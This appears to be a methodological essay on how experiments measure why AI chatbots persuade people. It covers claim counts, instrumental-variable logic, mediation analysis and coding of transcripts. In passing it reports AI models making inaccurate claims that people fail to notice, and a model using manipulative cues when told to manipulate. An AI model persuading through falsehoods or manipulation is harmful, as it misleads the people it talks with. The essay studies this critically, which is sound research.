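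The share rises to 75% among models that their own developers had trained for conversation, such as GPT-4o. But both figures reflect differences between models as well as between prompts, and a model that makes more claims may also write more clearly or follow the argument better. The figures therefore include the effects of anything else that increases with the number of claims.

Grok-3 is an exception to this pattern. With the information prompt in the third study, it made 35 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 claims and moved opinion by 15.5 points. Grok-3's claims were much less accurate, but both models made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, so the number of accurate claims doesn't explain the gap of nearly 4 points either.

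### Prompts as instruments

The regression across prompts resembles the instrumental variables method in economics. When researchers can't randomise the cause they care about, they look for something random that changes it, called an instrument. Here the prompt is the instrument and the number of claims is the suspected cause.

Random assignment of the prompts is only half of what the method needs. The prompts must also affect opinion through the number of claims and in no other way, a condition called the exclusion restriction. Write C<sub>p</sub> for the average number of claims under prompt *p*, and F<sub>p</sub> for the average level of some other persuasive feature. If each claim adds β points and each unit of the other feature adds γ, the slope across prompts is

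$$\text{Slope} = \beta + \gamma \times \frac{\text{Cov}(C_p, F_p)}{\text{Var}(C_p)}$$

The fraction is how much the other feature rises, across prompts, for each extra claim. The slope equals β only if the other feature doesn't persuade anyone or is unrelated to the number of claims.

The time a model spends arguing is a plausible second feature. A model told to use deep canvassing makes few claims partly because it spends its early turns asking questions. Suppose each claim itself adds 0.10 points, each extra percentage point of the conversation spent arguing adds 0.20, and each extra claim comes with one more percentage point of arguing. The slope is then 0.10 + (0.20 × 1) = 0.30, the same as in *Levers*. A developer using that slope would expect ten more claims to add 3 points, but they would add only 1 if the model made them without spending more of the conversation arguing.

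Having eight prompts allows a check of the exclusion restriction. If prompts work only through the number of claims, and each claim is equally persuasive, every prompt should produce about the same gain in persuasion per extra claim. The table compares each prompt in the third study with the basic one.

| Prompt | Extra claims | Extra opinion change (pp) | Change per extra claim (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
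| Information | +17.5 | +2.81 | 0.16 |
| Debate | +8.4 | +1.16 | 0.14 |
| Free combination | +8.1 | +1.87 | 0.23 |
| Social norms | +7.6 | −0.91 | −0.12 |
| Storytelling | +2.6 | −0.80 | −0.31 |
| Deep canvassing | −2.0 | −3.47 | 1.76 |
| Moral reframing | −2.2 | −1.82 | 0.81 |

Some of these ratios are imprecise, but chance can't explain all the differences between them. The interval for the information prompt runs from about 0.11 to 0.21, and the one for deep canvassing from about 1.3 to 2.2. Deep canvassing made the AI three and a half points less persuasive while removing only two claims, so most of the loss must have another cause, unless those two claims were extraordinarily persuasive. The eight averages typically fall about 1.2 points from the best straight line, whereas sampling error alone would put them about 0.3 points away. A logarithmic curve, which gives early claims more weight,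 fits no better.

Reward modelling, which chose the most promising of several draft replies at each turn, leads to the same conclusion. In the Llama models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation and raised persuasion by 2.32 points. Hackenburg and colleagues take both increases as support for their explanation. But at 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only 0.35 points, about 15% of the gain. Reward modelling presumably also selected replies that were more persuasive for other reasons.

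Claims could still be an important cause of persuasion. But these comparisons show that the prompts and the training also affected persuasion in other ways, so the 0.30 isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of adding one claim.

### Laypeople, debaters and chatbots on one line

In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues extended the comparison to humans. Across 13 human and AI conditions, they related persuasive effects to the logarithm of the average number of claims, so going from 3 claims to 6 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The fit was very close (R² = 0.89) and almost the same for humans and AI separately (0.89 and 0.90).

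The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is some evidence against the idea that AI persuades people simply by saying more. Counting only accurate claims lowered the R² to 0.75. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, as one would expect if people respond to whatever looks like evidence. If people could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

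The human R² of 0.89 comes from only four groups: random laypeople, laypeople who had done well in a persuasion tournament, elite debaters, and the same debaters after coaching. With four points, its p-value is about .06. The study randomly assigned people to talk with one of the groups, but it did not randomly vary how many claims the groups made. Elite debaters differ from random laypeople in many ways besides the number of facts they use.

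In the first of the 2026 experiments, the AI beat every human group by 4.6 to 8.2 points. To test whether the number of claims explained this gap, the researchers regressed persuasiveness on the log number of claims and whether the persuader was human. With the number of claims held constant, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than the AI (−3.0 to 1.1 for the difference), so most of the gap disappeared. When the regression also included the AI restricted to human length and speed, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0).

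This adjustment depends heavily on the fitted curve. Debaters averaged about 3 claims per conversation before coaching, and the unrestricted AI averaged about 37. To compare them at the same number of claims, the regression has to assume that the same curve applies to both across the whole range between them. The restricted AI, with about 12 claims, fills part of that range, and including it changed the sign of the estimate.

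### Predicting the study's own interventions

The study changed the number of claims by restricting the AI and by coaching the debaters. If the number of claims explains persuasion, a single slope relating claims to persuasion should predict the effects of both changes, as well as the gaps between the humans and the AI.

Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3.0 to 4.6. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The natural logarithm of 37/12 is 1.13, which implies a slope of 4.2 / 1.13 = 3.7 points per log unit, or 2.6 points per doubling of claims. The AI's 6.0-point lead over the uncoached debaters gives a second estimate. The logarithm of 37/3 is 2.51, so the slope is 2.4 points per log unit, or 1.7 points per doubling.

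The table uses these two slopes, and the straight-line slope from *Levers*, to predict each contrast. All effects are in percentage points.

| Contrast | Claims | *Levers* slope | Log slope from the restriction | Log slope from the debaters' gap | Observed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of restricting the AI | 37 to 12 | −7.5 | −4.2 (fitted) | −2.7 | −4.2 (−5.5 to −2.8) |
| Effect of coaching the debaters | 3.0 to 4.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
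| AI's lead over uncoached debaters | 37 and 3.0 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 6.0 (fitted) | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.4) |
| AI's lead over coached debaters | 37 and 4.6 | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Restricted AI's lead over coached debaters | 12 and 4.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |

The coaching result is compatible with the claims explanation and also with claims having no effect. Coached debaters made 54% more claims and didn't become significantly more persuasive, but they had made few claims to begin with, so the increase was small in absolute terms. All three slopes predict a gain well within the observed interval. The debaters would have needed to make about twice as many claims as before for the experiment to have had an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

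The tie between the coached debaters and the restricted AI is harder to explain by the number of claims. The AI made more than two and a half times as many, and every slope implies a lead of at least 2 points for the AI, but the interval for the observed difference only goes up to 1.6. Even if the restriction's effect was 2.8 points, the low end of its interval, the predicted lead is still 2.4 points.

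The log slope from the restriction also predicts that the unrestricted AI would beat the coached debaters by almost 8 points, about twice its actual lead. The shallower slope roughly matches that lead but underestimates the loss from the restriction. A likely reason is that the restriction made people wait for replies as well as removing claims.

These misses are consistent with the R² of 0.89. If the 13 effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, that R² still leaves typical misses of about 1 point, and the predicted difference between two conditions can be off by more. Although the number of claims separates weak persuaders from strong ones well, it is a poor predictor of the difference between two conditions of similar strength.

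The debaters were more persuasive per claim than the AI. They may have chosen their facts better, and they may also have relied more on arguments that the count leaves out. For example, one of the study's topics was whether the UK should keep the monarchy, and a debater could argue that nobody should inherit public office without making a claim that can be fact-checked.

According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jillian Fisher, an AI and society expert at the University of Washington, considers it an open question why facts make chatbots more persuasive but not humans. The 2026 results don't settle whether humans are an exception. The human groups that made more claims were more persuasive, but coaching changed the debaters' claims too little to test whether making more claims makes humans more persuasive.

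### Three ways a longer list could persuade

The three readings mentioned earlier are that each claim adds a little persuasive effect, that a longer list is more likely to include the one claim that would persuade a particular person, and that people take the list's length as a sign of a strong case. All three predict that longer lists persuade more, so we can't distinguish between them using data on the number of claims alone.

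The second reading can be written as a formula. If each claim has a probability *q* of being one that moves the person, and the claims are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 9%, at least one of 12 claims succeeds with 68% of people, and at least one of 37 succeeds with 97%. The ratio of these is 0.7, which matches the share of its effect that the AI kept under the restriction. At the same *q*, a debater's 4.6 claims would succeed with only 35% of people. To tie with the restricted AI, each of the debater's claims would need about a 22% chance of success. Someone who listens well and picks facts to suit the listener might manage that, so this reading can fit the tie more naturally than one in which every claim is worth the same. But it can also fit many other results, because *q* is free to vary, and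 it assumes that all persuasion comes from hits.

To test the first reading, researchers could randomise the number of claims. They could write a pool of relevant, accurate claims about the car-free centre and have the AI use 5, 15 or 25 of them, drawn at random for each person. If the model chose the claims itself, it would probably use its best ones first, and later claims would look weak for that reason alone. If each claim adds the same small amount, going from 5 to 15 claims should increase persuasion as much as going from 15 to 25. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a study would need about 1,000 people in total to detect a 2.6-point difference between 5 and 15 claims with 80% power. The versions with fewer claims would need extra material to match the length of the others, and explaining the same claims further would probably distract least.

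To test the second reading, researchers should first ask each person for their main objection. They would then independently randomise whether the AI makes 5 claims or 15, and whether one of them answers that objection. The nurse would hear either about the night buses or a claim that answers someone else's worry. If people are persuaded mainly by the one claim that answers their objection, ten extra claims should help much less once the nurse has heard about the buses. If every claim adds a little, the extra claims should help equally whether or not she has heard about them. If the extra claims added 3 points without the answer and 1 point with it, detecting that 2-point interaction would take about 7,000 people.

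Testing the third reading requires changing how many claims there seem to be without changing the content. The AI could make the same five claims to everyone and tell a random half that they come from a list of 40, which could be true. Under the first two readings, both groups should be equally persuaded, because they hear the same facts. If people use quantity as a cue, those told about the other 35 claims should change their views more. A second version would add ten true claims with no bearing on the policy, such as the number of bus stops in the city. These should make the AI more persuasive only if people count the claims without weighing them.

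How much people care may affect whether they evaluate each fact or are swayed by the number of facts. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo examined this possibility in 1984 by studying how involvement changes people's responses to the quantity and quality of arguments. A nurse who has to get home at three in the morning has a reason to check whether each fact bears on her problem. Someone who lives in another city and is being paid to chat about the plan for nine minutes may just notice that the AI seems to know a lot.

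## What must be assumed before a mediation analysis shows a mechanism?

Someone who hears a long list of facts from an AI may weigh each one or may simply conclude that the AI knows a lot. Both responses happen in the person's mind, so an experimenter can't assign them at random. Researchers often study such responses with mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through another variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. The mediator can be something people report, such as trust, or something researchers measure in the transcript, such as the number of claims.

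### Direct and indirect effects

The nurse would rate the car-free centre 48 after a persuasive chat and 37 after a neutral one. Suppose the persuasive chat also raises her trust in the AI from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. To find out what the extra trust contributes, we would need to know how she would rate the car-free centre if she had the persuasive chat but her trust stayed at 4. If that rating is 45, the extra trust contributes 3 points (48 minus 45) of the 11-point difference, and this is the indirect effect. The other 8 points (45 minus 37) are the direct effect, which covers every route except trust.

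Write M<sub>i</sub>(x) for the value of the mediator when person *i* is in arm x (1 for persuasive, 0 for neutral), and Y<sub>i</sub>(x, m) for that person's opinion in arm x if the mediator has the value m. Then

$$\text{Indirect effect} = Y_i(1, M_i(1)) - Y_i(1, M_i(0))$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = Y_i(1, M_i(0)) - Y_i(0, M_i(0))$$

The two effects add up to the total effect. The average ratings in the two arms correspond to the 48 and the 37, but neither arm corresponds to the 45, because nobody has the persuasive chat together with the trust they would have had after the neutral chat. Researchers therefore need assumptions to estimate it.

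### What the usual method assumes

The usual method runs two regressions, where X is the arm:

$$M = \text{constant} + aX + \text{error}$$

$$Y = \text{constant} + c'X + bM + \text{error}$$

A standard mediation analysis fits two regressions. The first estimates how much the treatment changes the mediator (a). The second estimates how opinion varies with the mediator among people in the same arm (b), and how much opinion differs between arms at the same level of the mediator (c′). The estimated indirect effect is a × b, and the estimated direct effect is c′. If the chat raises trust by 1 point, and each extra point of trust goes with 3 points more support, the estimated indirect effect is 3 points of support.

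Random assignment protects *a* from confounding, but nobody randomised trust, so *b* could reflect other differences between trusting and suspicious people. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, prove that the data identify the average indirect effect under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. First, the treatment must be as good as random, which the experimenter can guarantee. Second, among people in the same arm with the same background, the mediator, here trust in the AI, must also be as good as random.

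Background here means only what researchers measured before the conversation, so the assumption also fails when the treatment changes something else that affects both the mediator and the outcome. If a persuasive chat has longer replies than a neutral one, and longer replies raise both trust and support, *b* will include some of the effect of length. Adjusting for length doesn't solve the problem, because length is a result of the treatment, and the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers want to divide up.

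Without sequential ignorability, an experiment that randomises only the treatment can't establish even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2012) show this for yes-or-no outcomes in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*.

The product *a × b* also requires the mediator to have the same effect on the outcome in both arms. *Three Mediation Stories Three Analytic Strategies* (2018) uses the example of families who move to a richer neighbourhood. If exposure to violence affects depression differently in those who move and those who stay, the standard approach doesn't work well. Such a difference is almost certain in persuasion experiments with a neutral control chat, because trusting an AI that argues for a car-free centre may change someone's view of the plan, while trusting one that talked about dogs won't. If each point of trust adds 2 points of support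 in the first chat and none in the second, a single regression across equal-sized arms will typically estimate *b* at about 1, which is wrong for both chats.

### A mediator that does nothing

An invented example shows how far the method can go wrong. Let U be a person's openness to change, and let U and e both vary randomly with a variance of 1. Trust and opinion follow

$$M = X + U + e$$

$$Y = 5X + 3U + \text{noise}$$

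Trust (M) doesn't appear in the equation for opinion (Y). Raising someone's trust would not change their opinion, so the true indirect effect is zero. The usual method nevertheless gives the following results.

1. Openness is the same on average in both arms, because the researchers assigned the arms at random. The first regression correctly finds that the chat raises trust by 1, so a = 1. The total effect on opinion is 5, also correct.
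2. Within an arm, trust varies only because of U and e, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2. Trust and opinion vary together because both contain U, and their covariance is 1 × 3 = 3.
3. The coefficient on trust is the covariance divided by the variance, so b = 3/2 = 1.5.
4. The estimated indirect effect is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and the direct effect is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The researchers report that trust mediates 30% of the effect.

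A larger sample would only narrow the interval around 30%. Adjusting for a perfect measure of openness taken before the chat would reduce the coefficient on trust to zero. But survey measures of personality are noisy. With a measure that is half noise, the coefficient would fall only to 1.0, and trust would still appear to mediate 20% of the effect.

### How strong would the hidden trait have to be?

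Imai, Keele and Yamamoto also propose a sensitivity analysis for this problem. It uses the correlation, ρ, between whatever else affects the mediator and whatever else affects the outcome. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The researcher instead tries a range of values and recalculates the indirect effect for each one. With r for the correlation between mediator and outcome within an arm, and σ<sub>M</sub> and σ<sub>Y</sub> for their standard deviations within an arm, the result is

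$$\text{Indirect effect}(\rho) = a\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_M}\left[\,r - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{1-\rho^2}}\,\right]$$

If the noise in the example has a variance of 9, then r is 0.5 and σ<sub>Y</sub>/σ<sub>M</sub> is 3.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.7 | −1.05 | −21% |

The true ρ is 0.5, because openness makes up half of the leftover variance in trust and half of that in opinion. The researchers wouldn't know this and couldn't learn it from the analysis. They would learn that a hidden trait of that strength would eliminate the indirect effect, and they would have to judge whether such a trait is plausible. The formula also shows that the indirect effect disappears when ρ equals r, so if the mediator is only weakly correlated with the outcome, a weak hidden trait is enough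 to explain the effect away.

### Reasoning and extreme wording

The 2025 preprint of *Just the Facts* reports a mediation analysis of the strategies that the AI used against conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues found that reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator of the fall in belief. Their No Facts arm supports the same conclusion and is stronger evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to the restricted AI. Within an arm, the AI's tactics depend partly on the participant. A believer who gives a specific, checkable reason is likely to get a specific rebuttal, and may also be the sort of person who responds to evidence. In the preprint, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more, so this trait could be U.

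"The only significant mediator" also sounds like "the only mediator", a much bigger claim. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. Most chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned the right or wrong answer to argue for, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose it. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with humans.

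To explain this gap of nearly 8 points, the researchers put five features of the persuaders' messages into one mediation model. Only the density of maximizers, words such as "completely" and "totally", was a significant mediator. Its indirect effect was 1.41 points (0.72 to 2.69), or about 18% of the gap. The estimate for the number of words was more than three times as large, at 4.84 points, but its interval ran from −1.42 to 10.89, so length could account for most of Claude's lead or none of it. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans wrote 14. Because few humans wrote as much as Claude, the data can hardly separate the effect of extra words from other differences between the two.

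Weak unmeasured confounding could also account for the maximizer result. The standard error that Liu and colleagues report implies that, among people with the same kind of persuader, maximizers and compliance had a correlation of only about 0.15, so a hidden ρ of about 0.15 would be enough to remove the whole indirect effect.

One possible confounder is the number of questions on which a persuader had to defend the right answer, which varied by chance. People accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones (89% against 46% with Claude), so this number should account for roughly 11% of the variation in compliance among people paired with Claude and 16% among people paired with a human. It would also affect the mediator if persuaders use maximizers such as "definitely" more often when they argue for the truth. It would have to explain only about a sixth of the variation in maximizers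 to remove the indirect effect. Researchers can check this easily because they know which answer each persuader had to defend.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more than Claude did but had no significant overall advantage over the humans from the first experiment. In the mediation analysis, the indirect effect through maximizers was still positive, at 1.61 points, but a negative direct effect offset it. Liu and colleagues describe their mediation analyses as exploratory and say that maximizers may be a proxy for another feature they didn't measure.

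### Ratings from people who have just been persuaded

When people report a mediator themselves, the outcome can also affect it, as it might have in the petition study. Suppose trust has no influence on opinion, but changing their minds makes people trust the AI more, with each point of opinion change adding 0.2 to their trust rating. A chat that moves opinion by 5 points will then raise trust by 1. If the chat leaves a variance of 9 in opinion unexplained, and the trust ratings contain separate noise with a variance of 1, the usual method gives trust a coefficient of 1.32 and attributes about 26% of the chat's effect to trust, although trust had no influence on opinion.

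The donation experiment in the 2026 study of expert persuaders may contain something like this. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated their partner on 14 items, two for each of the seven mechanisms from the petition study.

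The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms and all 14 items, though its instructions named only one of the mechanisms, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It led by 10.3 points out of 100 on that mechanism, and by more on two it had not been told to use: helping people plan how to act (15.0) and building up commitment (12.6).

The model may have used these techniques anyway, since asking for a donation naturally involves a next step. But people also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and thought that it made stronger arguments and taught them more. A partner who was better in every respect would produce this pattern, but so would a convincing conversation that left people with a good impression and raised all their ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the second possibility. If it explains the ratings, each of the seven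 mechanisms could appear to be a significant mediator when tested alone, and the results would not show which one led people to give.

The same study also suggests that people notice little of what happens in these conversations. In the political experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Ratings of learning are therefore a poor measure of how much people learned, though the impression of having learned may itself matter for persuasion.

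People's own explanations have similar limits. In the preprint of *Just the Facts*, participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. They may be right, as the No Facts arm suggests. But people might credit the evidence even if something else, such as the AI's patience, persuaded them, because being convinced by evidence is more flattering.

Researchers can detect a glow by adding a few items about things the AI certainly didn't do, such as describing its own visit to a project. If people who donated also rate those items higher than people who didn't, some of the other differences are inflated too.

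### Can the method at least rule mechanisms out?

Someone who accepts all these criticisms could still defend mediation analysis as a way to rule out candidate mechanisms. A variable can carry the treatment's effect only if the treatment changes it and it affects the outcome. If a candidate fails either test, the argument goes, researchers can rule it out.

The test of whether the treatment changes the mediator is fairly reliable because it depends only on random assignment. In the political experiments of the expert study, the AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders did, as well as fewer boosters (milder intensifiers such as "deeply") and fewer hedges (such as "maybe"). Extreme wording could therefore explain the AI's lead there only if it made messages less persuasive. Adjusting for all three features didn't reduce the lead either. So maximizers aren't a general explanation for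 AI's advantage over humans, though Liu and colleagues could still be right about the different model they tested in a quiz.

Even this test can miss a mechanism, because a treatment might raise trust in some people and lower it in others, leaving the average unchanged even though trust matters a great deal.

In the flood-barrier experiment in *Personalized to Persuade*, neither warmth nor references to the person's background detectably changed trust. Each led to a total loss of about 7 points, but the estimated indirect effect through trust was only about −0.3 points in both cases. The intervals for this indirect effect run from about −1.2 to 0.4 points for warmth and from −1.2 to 0.6 for the references. If the assumptions hold, trust therefore accounts for no more than about a sixth of either loss.

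However, people rated their trust after they had made their decision. Suppose warmth raised trust, but emojis made the assistant less convincing for some other reason, and people who weren't convinced then rated it as less trustworthy. The two effects on trust could cancel out, and trust would look irrelevant. The links between trust and persuasion in this study are also hard to interpret. People who thought the assistant competent were more persuaded, while those who felt emotionally secure with it were less persuaded, even though the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated. The paper says that associations measured after the decision don't establish trust as a mechanism.

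The other test, whether the mediator affects the outcome, is much less reliable, because a hidden trait can conceal a real effect as easily as it can create a false one. Let M now be the number of claims the AI makes, in some convenient unit, and let U be scepticism. Sceptics draw out more claims but are harder to move:

$$M = X + U + e$$

$$Y = 3.5X + 1.5M - 3U + \text{noise}$$

Claims now have a real effect of 1.5, which is 30% of the total effect of 5. Within an arm, though, scepticism lowers the coefficient on claims by 1.5, to zero, so the researchers would wrongly rule out claims as a mechanism. Random errors in measuring a mediator also push its coefficient towards zero, so the method tends to favour the mediators that researchers measure best.

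### Changing the mediator

Researchers can instead change the mediator deliberately. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, call this a step in the right direction but warn that even experiments can't overcome some threats to inference about mediators. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, likewise note that randomising both the treatment and the mediator isn't enough to show a mechanism.

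Researchers might measure the effect of a prompt on the mediator in one experiment and the effect of the mediator on opinion in another, then multiply the two. The product can differ from the average indirect effect because the mediator may affect different people differently. Imai (2022), in slides also titled *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives a case in which both average effects are +0.2 but the average indirect effect is −0.2.

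Ten people are enough to reproduce it. Suppose a story would win the support of six of them and lose the support of the other four. The prompt leads the AI to tell a story to three of those four and to drop one it would have told the fourth. It doesn't change whether the other six hear a story. On average, the prompt adds 0.2 stories per person (three more and one fewer), and a story wins 0.2 supporters per person (six gained and four lost). But the prompt's effect through stories is −0.2 supporters per person, because it loses three supporters and gains one.

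Several designs replace sequential ignorability with assumptions that researchers can sometimes make more plausible. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) develops the parallel, crossover and encouragement designs in this table.

| Design | Example with an AI persuader | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the mediator alone | Tell people that their partner is an AI or an expert, as Boissin and colleagues did | The label changes only who people think they are talking to | Doesn't show how much of the AI's effect passes through the mediator |
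| Controlled direct effect | Compare an information prompt with a basic one when both versions make ten claims | A claim the researchers require works like one the model chose to make | The answer applies only to conversations with ten claims |
| Parallel | Run that comparison on one random half of the sample, and leave the number of claims free in the other half | As above, and the prompt's direct effect is the same whatever the number of claims | A much larger sample |
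| Crossover | Count the claims someone hears under one prompt, then give them the other prompt with the same number | The first chat doesn't influence the second | Needs two comparable issues, since people can't forget the first chat |
| Encouragement | Suggest to a random half that they ask for evidence | The suggestion affects opinion only by changing the number of claims | Informative only about people who act on the suggestion |
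| Blocking | Limit the AI's length and speed, as in the debater experiment | The limit changes nothing else that persuades | Other changes, such as longer waits, are hard to avoid |

In the parallel design, suppose the information prompt does 3 points better than the basic prompt when the model chooses how many claims to make, and 1 point better when both versions make ten. The direct effect is then 1 point, and the other 2 points pass through the number of claims, provided the direct effect doesn't depend on that number. But if the information prompt also leads the model to explain each claim better, its direct advantage will grow with the number of claims, and the 2 points will include some of that advantage. The 2-point estimate is an interaction, so detecting it would again take about 7,000 people.

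The crossover design avoids the assumption about equal direct effects, but it is poorly suited to studying persuasion. Someone who has just changed her mind about a car-free centre may start the next chat with more respect for the AI, or more suspicion. Researchers could randomise the order of the prompts and check whether the first chat affects the second, but if it does, they will have to analyse only the first chats.

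The designs also work better for mediators that describe what the AI does than for psychological ones such as trust. A researcher can require a model to make ten claims and count them afterwards to check that it did, but can't set the nurse's trust at 4. Researchers can only encourage trust, for example by truthfully telling a random half of participants that independent reviewers found the AI accurate. This would probably raise trust, but it might also lead people to read the AI's claims less critically or stop asking questions, and either could change their opinion by a route other than trust. Researchers therefore have to measure these side effects too.

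## What can be learned by coding transcripts after the conversation?

Every experiment with a live chatbot leaves a transcript of each conversation, so researchers can look for features that nobody thought to randomise. First they write a codebook, which defines each feature and gives examples. A person or a language model then uses the codebook to score every message or conversation, for example by counting factual claims or recording whether the AI appealed to fear. Finally, the researchers relate these scores to how much people's beliefs changed.

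Writing a codebook means settling many small questions. In the car-free example, the AI told the nurse that two similar cities kept their night buses running after they closed their centres to cars. One coder might count this as one claim and another as two, one per city.

### Counting 466,769 claims

The claim counts in *Levers* come from this kind of pipeline. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 fact-checkable claims from 668,823 messages written by the AI models. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

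To validate the pipeline, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages and rated their accuracy. Their results agreed well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.87 (0.84 to 0.90) for the average of their counts and 0.84 (0.79 to 0.88) for accuracy. But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them so that the number of claims was spread evenly from 0 to 10.

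This range probably covers most messages from the other models. Even Grok-3, which made 35 claims per conversation with the information prompt, would average only about 5 per message over seven turns. Differences in style are a bigger gap in the validation. Another model might put four figures in one sentence or list them as bullet points, and GPT-4o might split these into claims differently from a human. Nobody has checked this for the other models, although comparisons between models depend on it.

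The even spread also makes the correlation higher than it would be across typical messages, which averaged only 0.7 claims. If every count from 0 to 10 is equally common, a correlation of 0.87 implies errors with a standard deviation of about 1.8 claims. In a set of messages whose true counts had a standard deviation of only 1.5, errors of that size would lower the correlation to about 0.64. The real figure is probably higher, because GPT-4o is unlikely to miscount by 1.8 claims when a message has none. The correlation also can't reveal consistent overcounting, since it would be 1 even if GPT-4o found exactly twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message.

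### The person helps to write the transcript

The AI's messages depend on what the person types, which is often a bigger problem than coding errors. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in their Google DeepMind experiments and also had their model talk with simulated participants. When told to manipulate, the model used a cue in 64.5% of its replies to simulated people and 30.3% of its replies to real people. They think the difference is probably because the two kinds of participant behave differently, although they were also free to prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was involved.

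If the people who prompt the AI to use a feature are also easier to persuade, the feature will seem persuasive even if it has no effect, as trust did in the mediation example. Suppose 1,000 people talk with the same AI. Half are receptive and move by 12 points, and half are sceptical and move by 4. Receptive people chat about their own lives, which often leads the AI to tell a story, while sceptics ask for sources. The stories have no effect on anyone.

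| | Receptive people | Sceptical people | Average opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard a story | 300 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Heard no story | 200 | 400 | 6.7 |

Conversations with stories moved people 3.3 points further, but only because three-quarters of the people in them were receptive. If sceptics had prompted the AI to tell stories, as they often prompt it to make claims, storytelling would have looked harmful.

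Comparing only the conversations that contain a feature can mislead a researcher even when people are randomly assigned to prompts. Suppose a second random group of 1,000 gets a new prompt, which leads the AI to tell a story to 90% of each kind of person. Both prompts move opinion by 8 points on average. But if the researcher keeps only the conversations with stories, the average is 10 points for the old prompt and 8 for the new one. The new prompt looks worse because the two sets of conversations contain different mixes of people.

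In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2018), Jacob Montgomery, Brendan Nyhan and Michelle Torres showed that leading political science journals often published experiments with this problem. A post-treatment variable is anything measured after random assignment that the treatment could have affected, which includes everything in a transcript.

This risk applies mildly to the accuracy figures in *Levers*. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation, which excluded conversations with no claims. Nearly everyone therefore stays in the comparison when a prompt makes the AI state facts to nearly everyone, but a prompt that produces few facts may leave mainly the people who asked for them. Counting false claims per conversation would avoid this, because a conversation without claims would count as zero.

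Coding only the AI's first message reduces the person's influence but doesn't always remove it. In the 2024 conspiracy study, the model received each person's written explanation of their belief before it wrote anything.

### When the coder is wrong

Random coding errors push a feature's slope towards zero, as they do with any mediator. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, the size of the loss is easy to calculate:

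$$\text{Estimated slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{\text{Var(true score)}}{\text{Var(true score)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

Random errors in GPT-4o's claim counts shrink the estimated slope to a fraction of its true value, and that fraction is the reliability of the counts. If human counts were perfect and GPT-4o's correlation with them was 0.87, the reliability would be 0.87², or 0.76. A true slope of 0.30 points per claim would then appear as 0.23 in a comparison of individual conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues largely avoided this by comparing averages for whole prompts, because random errors cancel out over many conversations, although errors that differ between prompts do not.

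If a coder's errors depend on whether the person was persuaded, they can create a false relationship between what the AI did and persuasion. Suppose the AI acknowledges people's worries in half of all conversations, and this has no effect on whether it persuades them. People who are persuaded end by thanking the AI, and the rest end annoyed. The coder reads the whole transcript, including these replies. When the person is thankful, the coder wrongly finds an acknowledgement in 20% of the conversations that don't have one. When the person is annoyed, the coder misses 20% of the acknowledgements that are there. The coder therefore reports acknowledgements in 60% of the conversations that persuaded people and 40% of those that didn't, a false 20-point difference from a coder that is right 90% of the time.

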